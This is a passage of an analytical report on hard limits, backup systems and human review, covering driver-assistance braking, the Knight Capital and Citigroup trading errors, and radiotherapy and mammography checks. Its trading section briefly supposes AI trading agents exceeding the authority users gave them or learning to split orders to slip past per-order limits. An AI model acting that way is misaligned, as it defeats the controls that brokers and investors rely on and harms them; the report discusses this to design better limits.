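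The safety benefit of the second stack is so far a company claim. NVIDIA does not say how often the stack overrides the model, how often it does so wrongly, or which sensors and computers the two share. The CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, and NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed, but the rating covers the whole car, including crash protection. Any good crash record would also be partly due to the driver, who must supervise this "level 2" driver assistance system at all times.

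Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, so no driver can step in. Waymo says a separate collision-avoidance system can stop the car if the main one misses something. IIHS-HLDI found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, but that result covers the complete vehicle and doesn't measure how much the backup contributes. Waymo could show this by publishing how often the backup brakes and what would probably have happened if it hadn't.

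Tesla has instead removed sensors, dropping the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and starting to remove the ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects, in 2022. Its cars now rely on cameras. Elon Musk, the chief executive, argues that conflicting signals from different sensors create ambiguity, which is more dangerous than relying on one kind. Tesla also developed a high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but gave it up after finding that it added more noise than useful information. Both reasons appear in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, so they are best read as a summary of Tesla's position.

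NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the website Electrek, says the inquiry covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In all nine, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. The agency has demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It is also examining a 2024 change that turned the alert for a degraded system from red to yellow and removed its sound.

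The investigation has not established that removing radar caused the crashes. Nine crashes are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven in similar conditions, and a fair test would compare cars with and without radar in the same fog. Still, a different kind of sensor should help most in these conditions, because radar works much better than a camera through fog and dust and isn't affected by glare. According to 快科技, Musk privately acknowledged that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said at the time that no good enough radar was available.

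A radar can serve a separate emergency brake that acts only when a collision is very close, without feeding the main controller. This avoids the problem Musk correctly identifies with conflicting sensors, which arises when the main controller has to combine them into one picture of the road. The radar can still cause spurious trips, in which the emergency brake activates for an obstacle that isn't there.

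### The price of braking for nothing

Unnecessary braking is the best reason for switching emergency braking off, and the evidence on how dangerous it is is mixed. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of these may have followed unnecessary braking, but drivers also hit cars that brake for good reason.

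A complete stop can be worse. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so it isn't clear whether emergency braking was involved.

On balance, a developer should leave the factory emergency braking on unless tests show that it causes more harm than it prevents. If it conflicts with the AI driver, the developer should usually fix the conflict, as Uber eventually did, or make the brake act slightly later, rather than remove it. The developer should also record every activation and check whether there was a real obstacle. After an emergency stop in a fast lane, the car needs a safe way to start moving again because vehicles behind could hit it.

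## Which simple limits stopped losses in automated trading?

Automated trading gives unusually clear evidence on hard limits, because trading systems record the value of each order that a limit blocks or lets through. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two expensive failures. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012, and a Citigroup trader mistakenly put a $444 billion basket of shares up for sale in 2022. Neither case involved machine learning, since Knight's order router was ordinary software and Citigroup's algorithm split up orders according to past trading volumes.

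### How forgotten code flooded the market

Knight was a US brokerage that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router took each customer's order (the "parent") and could split it into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the loss. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it back nine years:

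1. Until 2003, Knight used a router function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight intended to delete.
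4. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no rule that a second technician must check.
5. On 1 August, the flag switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

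The counter had been a hard limit, but it was part of the code it limited, so one careless edit disabled it. Another part of Knight's systems recognised that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. (A later section covers tests that can expose forgotten code.)

### The $2 million limit that stopped nothing

The unwanted shares went into a holding account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected this limit to the router, so exceeding it had no effect.

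If the positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with 3% of the final position. The pace was surely uneven, and the account held other positions, but the exact limit clearly mattered much less than connecting it to something that could stop the orders.

What the limit measured did matter. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would have let nearly all of them through. Knight also had a limit on prices, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The SEC pointed out that Knight lacked a simple check to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check could have worked without anyone knowing why the system had failed, as could a comparison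 of level and inflow on the Buncefield tank.

An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

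The staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. An automatic stop would have given them time to find the fault without increasing the loss.

Knight had missed earlier chances to notice the gap. In October 2011, one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. When its compliance department reviewed the firm's controls that year, staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke of the SEC said that brokers must ask this about every component. The same applies to a team replacing a controller, since it can't find a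 missing safeguard by listing the existing ones.

### Hard limits and warnings in the same trade

Citigroup's error allows a closer comparison, because one order encountered both hard limits and warnings. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank of England), investigated the error. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order passed through the bank's systems.

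On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the total in one field on the screen. That field showed the number of units multiplied by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1, and the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

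The order then met the following protections:

| Protection | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 646 warnings that a trader could dismiss | The trader overrode them all with one click | None |
| Hard limits on each stock: $2 billion or 200 million shares | They cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
| A final confirmation box showing about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
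| Refusals because of missing data or closed markets | The trading system rejected 7 orders | $7 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | The monitoring desk did not escalate them | None |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | They halted 242 orders | $163 billion |

The suspensions came after selling had begun, so part of that $163 billion had already reached the market. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after sending the order, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

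The hard limits stopped more than half of the basket, but the warnings stopped none of it, partly because of how Citigroup presented them. A single pop-up listed 711 messages, 65 of them about hard limits, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override the warnings without scrolling through the rest. One message should have given the value of the whole basket, but market data was missing, so it showed only that the value could not be found. The missing data therefore weakened both the trader's own check and the most useful warning, which is a common-cause failure.

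The confirmation box showed the remaining total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK". Poor layout does not explain that decision, but habit may have been a factor. After a smaller incident in November 2020, another trader told the bank that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with data and price limits. The Therac-25's operators had similarly learned to dismiss messages. Citigroup's auditors had found in 2020 that nobody monitored how traders overrode the warnings in this system, so the bank had little idea whether the warnings worked.

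Regulators' notices don't include orders that traders cancel after reading a warning, so one trade can't show that warnings are useless. Warnings can also catch errors too small to trigger a hard limit. If the trader had typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the existing warning at $100 million could have caught the error, but the $4 billion hard limit that Citigroup later added for whole baskets would not have. Turning that warning into a hard limit would block large orders that clients want. A bank therefore needs a hard limit that no legitimate order should reach, and a warning for orders that are unusual but possible. The warning would probably work better if it showed the basket's total on its own and asked the trader to type the amount again.

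### Slow selling as a hidden safeguard

The algorithm received orders worth $189 billion and had sold less than 1% of that when the trader cancelled them. The automatic suspensions helped, and so did the algorithm's method of dividing each order into small parts and spreading them over the day according to the usual trading volume at each hour. Traders use this method to get a price close to the day's average, but on 2 May it also gave the trader time to notice the mistake.

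The slow pace was probably a hidden safeguard. A learned algorithm might sell faster to get a better price, leaving the bank less time to catch an error. Before switching to one, a team should set a separate hard limit on how much the algorithm can sell per minute.

The trader discovered the error at 9:07 in a separate system that measured the desk's market exposure. The trader expected a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million, growing quickly. This check worked because it used a different source of information from the order screen.

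The people monitoring trading did worse. The usual desk was on leave, and the desk covering for it spent part of the time calling colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

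### How limits go missing

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since May 2013, but the bank never added it to the London version of the same software. The FCA found that this limit would have cancelled the entire order. A second limit, which blocked any order above 95% of a stock's average daily trading, would also have cancelled it. Citigroup applied that limit to orders sent straight to the market but not to those sent through its algorithms.

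Some existing limits were too loose. The hard limit on a single stock was $2 billion, 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added both missing limits, cut the limit per stock to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

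A limit is also weaker if the people it restrains can change it. In another Citigroup system, which gave clients automatic price quotes, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the traders did not know they needed approval.

An incident at Citigroup is especially relevant to projects that replace existing controls. In January 2021, the business asked its engineers to switch off some checks in the order router because another system already performed them upstream. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's checks for duplicate orders, volume and price. Nothing seemed wrong until May, when the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange noticed first, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup's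 staff stopped it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority explains that Citigroup's own monitors missed the problem because a disabled check sends no alerts. It looked the same as a working check with nothing to report. After removing any safeguard, engineers should send test orders that each remaining check ought to block. The tests should follow each order through every system that handles it. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, which could not reveal gaps between them.

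### The US rule on limits before trading

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. As the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on credit or capital
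- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

A broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the broker must be able to monitor the limits directly, and that only the broker may adjust them during the day. It can use software from an exchange or another supplier, but not from the customer whose orders the software checks. The rule separates the power to place orders from the power to loosen the limits. A learned trading model needs the same separation, so it should have no access to its own limits.

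The rule covers orders from both people and programs. If an electronic system helps carry out a trade, the checks before the trade must also be automatic. The SEC leaves the thresholds to brokers' judgement, but brokers must be able to explain why they chose each one and how it limits their losses. They must also review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

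Knight's loss shows that a rule like this prevents losses only if firms put the required controls in place. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and nobody noticed that it didn't say Knight actually complied. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule because it had no adequate check where orders left the router and no automatic stop tied to the firm's capital.

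### Trading halts and their side effects

Exchanges have their own limits, which apply to a stock or a whole market instead of one firm. Under the US system, called limit up-limit down, each stock may trade only within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell steeply at the opening, and the system paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 securities. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. Dealers value these funds using the prices of the shares they hold. Because some of those shares were not trading, dealers were less willing to buy the funds, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The pauses may well have prevented other trades at absurd prices,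 but they also made it harder to correct the funds' prices.

China introduced a trading halt for its whole stock market on 4 January 2016. A fall of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January. Each time, its loss grew from 5% to 7% within ten minutes of trading resuming. The authorities withdrew the system after four trading days.

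One explanation is that traders who expect the market to halt hurry to sell before it does, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. It makes sense in theory, but studies of real markets disagree about how often it happens. The effect is hard to measure because prices near a threshold are usually falling for some other reason too. China's two thresholds were also unusually close together, whereas US exchanges halt the whole market at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%.

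A broker's own limits should cause much less of this rush, because other traders can't see how close the broker is to reaching them. But blocking an order can also create risk. Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset a risk the bank had taken on for a client, so blocking the whole basket would have left the bank exposed until someone entered the order correctly. That is a much smaller problem than selling $444 billion of shares by mistake, but a firm should decide in advance who will deal with a blocked order and how quickly.

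### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Hard limits are now common. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money, and all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many firms placed these controls on an internal server, which blocked orders that broke a limit from leaving the firm. Knight's router had lacked adequate controls at the point where orders left the firm.

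The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports weaknesses mostly in how firms managed their trading limits. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff did not understand how they worked. Some firms' tests covered too few kinds of market stress. The regulator required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they made progress. The review did not discuss machine learning.

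The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA, 2025), which oversees brokers in the US, found some of the same faults that had hurt Knight and Citigroup. Some brokers had set limits at unreasonable levels, exempted certain types of order from price checks, or had no procedure to make sure temporary limit increases ended. Others let an exchange choose their limits. FINRA recommends regular tests of whether hard limits block orders. It also suggests that staff write down why they release an order that triggered a warning, and that a supervisor separately review the reasons. This would give a firm the record of overrides that Citigroup lacked.

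FINRA also discusses AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks without predefined rules. It warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, or harm investors by optimising a badly designed reward. It suggests that firms consider which actions need a person's approval and how to restrict what an agent can do. At the time, brokers mostly used generative AI to summarise documents, so FINRA was mainly describing possible risks rather than trading losses it had seen.

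Interest in trading by AI agents has grown since then. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on a House committee asked the SEC for its views on AI agents that trade through brokers for ordinary investors. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI in 2027.

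When a broker lets an agent trade, human approval is a weak substitute for a hard limit. An agent can produce requests faster than anyone can read them, and Citigroup's trader approved $196 billion with one click. Limits on single orders are also not enough, because an agent rewarded for completing trades might learn to split a large order into smaller ones that each pass. The broker should also cap the total value and number of orders over a short period, track both totals outside the agent's software, and stop the agent automatically when it reaches either cap.

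## Which human checks are worth keeping in medicine?

Hospital studies are much better evidence of how often human checks fail than the Citigroup case, because one trader's careless click can't show a rate. Researchers have watched nurses check each other's work, planted errors in radiotherapy plans to see who finds them, and compared one reader with two in a large trial of breast screening. The studies of nurses and most of those on radiotherapy involved no machine learning, so they mainly show which checks were useful before AI was introduced.

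### Two nurses and one answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient gets them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

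A "double-check" can mean two things. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse tells the second nurse the answer, for instance by holding up a syringe and saying it contains 4 millilitres. The second nurse then only has to agree, and may repeat the first nurse's mistake. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated the two.

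*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes independent checks from primed ones. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses on nine wards of a paediatric hospital, which required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of the 3,563, an incomplete check or none on 231, and an independent check on 36, or 1%. An audit of signatures would probably have found that staff followed the policy more than 90% of the time.

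These compulsory checks had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. With only 231 doses for comparison, a modest benefit is still possible. Only 36 checks were independent, which is far too few to show whether independent checking works. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, responded to the earlier review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, which accepts that good studies are lacking but still recommends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously.

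Optional checks did better. When the policy didn't require a second nurse, the first nurse still asked for one about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29% lower in those cases. Perhaps nurses ask when something looks odd, which gives the second nurse a reason to check carefully, or perhaps careful nurses ask more often.

Simulations show how a check can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that the double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the wrong step together without noticing the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a proper double-check.

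Westbrook and colleagues measured 6.4 minutes per double-check, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* summarises a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. If both sets of figures applied to one hospital, its nurses would spend about 124 hours on checks to prevent one error, which might have been harmless. That is a reason to reserve double-checks for the few drugs where a mistake can kill, and to have the second nurse check those independently.

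### Which radiotherapy checks catch errors

Radiotherapy has many more checks, and researchers have ranked them. A physician outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan, a planner designs the beams, a medical physicist reviews the plan, and therapists position the patient and run the machine. Interlocks like those the Therac-25 lacked can stop a wrong beam, but they can't detect when a correct beam is aimed at the wrong place.

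Ford and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, collected 4,407 incident reports from two academic clinics. No patient had come to harm, but 292 of the incidents could have been serious. The researchers judged which of 15 common checks could have caught each of these 292. The physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have caught 63% of them, and every other check could have caught less than 50%.

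A check that could catch an error may still miss it, so later studies measured what physicists actually catch. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) traced real errors that had passed through the review. *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tested eight physicists on mock patient charts containing hidden errors. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) examined two years of incident reports from the researchers' own department.

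| Study | What the physicist's review faced | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, 2012 | Serious incidents, judged afterwards | 63% (could have caught) |
| Gopan and colleagues, 2016 | 125 real errors it could have caught | 38% |
| Gopan and colleagues, 2018 | Planted errors, 113 chances to find one | 67% |
| Riegel and colleagues, 2022 | 22 reports of poor plans | 32% |

The figures from real work are about half the figure from planted errors. Physicists may concentrate harder in a test, and the mix of errors was different. Incident reports can also make the review look worse than it is, because a physicist who fixes a mistake on the spot may not report it, or better than it is, because they omit errors that nobody found. Planted errors avoid both problems because the researcher knows how many there are.

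Detection rates also vary widely by type of error. In the 2018 test, physicists caught 92% of cases in which the planned dose differed from the prescription. None noticed when the plan used the wrong CT scan, although only a handful of reviews included that error and the true detection rate could be as high as 39%. A department that relies on the review to catch both errors may have almost no protection against using the wrong scan.

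### Why an expensive check can rank low

Modern radiotherapy varies the intensity of each beam across its width. Before the first session, many clinics deliver the treatment plan to a detector with no patient on the table and compare the measured dose with the calculated one. This check takes equipment and staff time for each plan. Ford and colleagues found that it added little to the other checks. An earlier analysis, *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures* (Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, 2011), put its detection rate close to zero.

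The errors a beam measurement can catch depend largely on when it is made. In *A quantification of the effectiveness of EPID dosimetry*, Bojechko, Phillips and colleagues (2015) studied a flat panel on the treatment machine that can measure the beam. The panel could have caught about 6% of the incidents with external X-ray beams if used before treatment, and 74% if used during the first session, with the patient in place. Most of these incidents involved the patient's position, which no test on an empty table can detect. The 2011 analysis gave a higher figure of 83% for measurement during treatment, but Elekta, which makes radiotherapy machines, helped fund it. Both figures, like the 63% for plan review, are judgements about what could be detected, and the panel may well catch fewer incidents in daily use.

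The measurement on an empty table also does poorly at its intended purpose of finding plans that the machine won't deliver correctly. Kry's *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* used 337 cases in which clinics had irradiated a standard dummy head and neck for an outside auditor. The clinics' own measurements flagged 6% of the failing cases, while recalculating the dose with separate software flagged 72%. According to the paper, neither method did well at finding more modest errors.

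A low rank isn't enough reason to drop a check, though. These rankings count past incidents, so a check against a rare but terrible machine fault will rank low until the fault occurs. The ranking also depends on the mix of errors, which changes when a model takes over the planning, so a department should rank its checks again using the errors it expects from the new system.

The ranking should also cover combinations of checks, because two checks can miss the same errors. A weaker check that finds different errors can add more than a second strong one. Ford and colleagues reached 97% with seven of 15 checks, and adding the other eight didn't improve the result. Bojechko and colleagues reached 91% for external X-ray beams by adding software that compares entries in the plan, partly with fixed rules. The software could catch errors in prescriptions and paperwork that a dose measurement doesn't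 detect.

### What stays when AI draws the contours

In radiotherapy, AI now does much of the contouring (outlining organs and tumours on scans), and some systems plan the whole treatment. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) approved nine contouring products in September 2023 on condition that a healthcare professional review every contour before use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) makes whoever approves a contour responsible for it. It recommends that departments test each system on their own patients, give reviewers dedicated time, have them check in a set order with the most dangerous areas first, and keep monitoring the system after launch. It also states that clinicians need separate training in reviewing contours, because this is a different skill from drawing them.

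The College has a good reason to keep clinician review. It considers this the only way to catch a one-off failure, where a system that usually works produces one badly wrong outline. An average accuracy score won't reveal such a failure. But the case for review rests more on the lack of an alternative than on proof that it works. NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* still lists contouring errors, harmful events and the time needed for review among the things that need more evidence.

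Automation can also remove hidden safeguards. Riegel and colleagues counted ordinary steps such as lining up two scans or designing the beams as checks, because the person doing them may notice a problem. When software does these steps, fewer people have looked at the plan before it reaches the physicist. The formal review hasn't changed, but the physicist now has to catch errors that a planner would have mentioned in passing.

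*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested physics review on treatment plans for 20 prostate cancer patients. An AI system drew the contours and planned the treatment, and the researchers deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both in five cases. The margin is a band around the target that allows for movement, and the wrong one was 3 mm wide instead of 4 to 6 mm. The narrower margin left too little dose at the edges. The median dose covering 98% of the correct prostate target fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, just below the required 57.

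Five physicists then reviewed the plans. They caught most of the wrong doses and never flagged a correct one. Two of them didn't check the margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught every margin error but also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct plans. If 1 plan in 100 had a wrong margin, even the one who flagged the fewest correct plans would raise about 37 false alarms for each real error, and colleagues would soon ignore the warnings. Neither a hint in the structure's name nor a reference outline helped.

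The sample was small, with five physicists from one hospital, but the explanation for the failure is convincing. A three-dimensional band is difficult to measure by hand, and different software draws it slightly differently. Court and colleagues are now changing their system so that it fills in the hospital's usual margin and warns any user who changes it. A fixed rule is well suited to comparing a number with a standard value, and using one gives the physicist more time for problems that no rule covers.

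A checklist may help physicists catch errors in automatically generated plans. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists such plans with planted errors. The physicists caught 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. Everyone used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a second test, trainees randomly assigned to work without a checklist caught 53% of errors and those assigned to use one caught 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicists had complained that 90 items were too many, so the trainees' list had 18, focused on what the AI was likely to get wrong.

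### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provides the best trial of removing a human check. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI scored each scan for risk, and two radiologists read the high-risk scans while one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial didn't test AI on its own.

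*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for 105,915 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This measure is demanding because it counts cancers that the readers missed.

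| | AI with one or two readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result passed narrowly. It doesn't show that the AI system reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

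The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Based on the percentages, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and about 260 without, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, and longer follow-up would help to tell the two groups apart.

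In the trial's interim analysis, screen readings fell by 44%. If each scan would otherwise have had two readings, only about one in eight kept its second reader. For the rest, the trial is good evidence that a hospital can drop the second radiologist if AI selects the scans and supports the first radiologist. The trial introduced both uses of AI together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It is weaker evidence about what happens after ten years, when many radiologists will never have read scans without the AI's marks.

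### Can the remaining person still check?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists calls it an important source of error in contouring. It also warns of *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. A physician who opens a scan with the AI's outline already on it is doing a primed check, much like the nurse with the syringe.

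Some evidence suggests that the choice of algorithm can affect treatment even when physicians review its output. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) studied bladder cancer treatment with different contouring algorithms. Physicians reviewed and adjusted the outlines, but the worse algorithm still led to the worse result. If the review had been fully effective, the choice of algorithm would have affected only how long the corrections took.

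A reliable model also makes the reviewer's job harder because serious errors become rare. Suppose the model makes one in 1,000 plans, and a physicist reviews ten plans a day. In a working year of 250 days, the physicist will meet two or three errors and, at the 67% rate from the planted-error test, catch one or two. For months at a time, careful checking and quick approval produce the same result. Uber's operator in Tempe was in a similar position. Attention is likely to drift under these conditions. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip checks, lists low perceived risk among the reasons, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

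People may also lose the skill itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study did not assign patients at random, those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been busier. The result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided skill, but it doesn't yet give a good estimate of how quickly that skill fades.

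Even a smaller loss of skill would matter when doctors are the fallback. A hospital that switches off a faulty model relies on its doctors to do as well as they did before the model came, and it usually has no recent data on whether they can.

### What a human check needs

A person is more likely to catch a model's error if they have information that didn't come from the model. The original prescription and the panel that measures the dose during treatment both provide this. A clinician could also outline the most critical organ before seeing the AI's version. Doing this for every patient would use up much of the time the AI saves, but doing it for one in 20 would keep the skill in use and show how far the two outlines differ. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, says that a clinician can't oversee a model properly without knowing how uncertain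 it is and how well it works for similar patients.

Reviewers also need protected time for the check. If a department buys an AI system to save planners' hours and then gives the physicists twice as many plans to review, it weakens the check even though the written procedure stays the same. The department should therefore include review time in the cost of the system from the start.

Authority to stop the work depends a lot on when the check happens. Until 2012, Riegel and colleagues' department discussed new patients once a week, after treatment had begun, and problems rarely led to a change. It then moved the discussion to a daily meeting that must take place before planning starts. The meeting led to changes in 28% of cases. For several common types of error, it also caught 50% to 91% of those that staff reported, a higher share than the physicist's later review. The people and their knowledge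 were much the same, but the requirement works like an interlock, and a correction no longer means interrupting a patient's treatment.

The same exercise can give reviewers practice and measure how well they catch errors. Nealon and colleagues plan to give each new user test plans with planted errors, and to allow access to the AI system only after the user finds every error. The Royal College of Radiologists also mentions deliberate errors as a way to test for bias. A department could continue this after training by adding a few faulty plans to the normal queue, with a hard limit that keeps them from reaching a patient. Reviewers would then see errors every month instead of twice a year.

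A department can test its reviewers with a manageable number of planted errors. If they catch 35 of 40, their true detection rate is probably between 74% and 95%. That is precise enough to notice a serious decline, provided that the department also counts false alarms, since a reviewer who flags everything would catch every planted error.

A catch rate of 67% means a probability of failure on demand of about 1 in 3. That is more than three times the figure in Frederickson's table for an operator responding to an alarm, so plan review is a much weaker safeguard than an engineer might assume. Until a department has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch, it would be prudent to assume that they miss at least a third of those that reach them, and to look for a second check that catches different errors.

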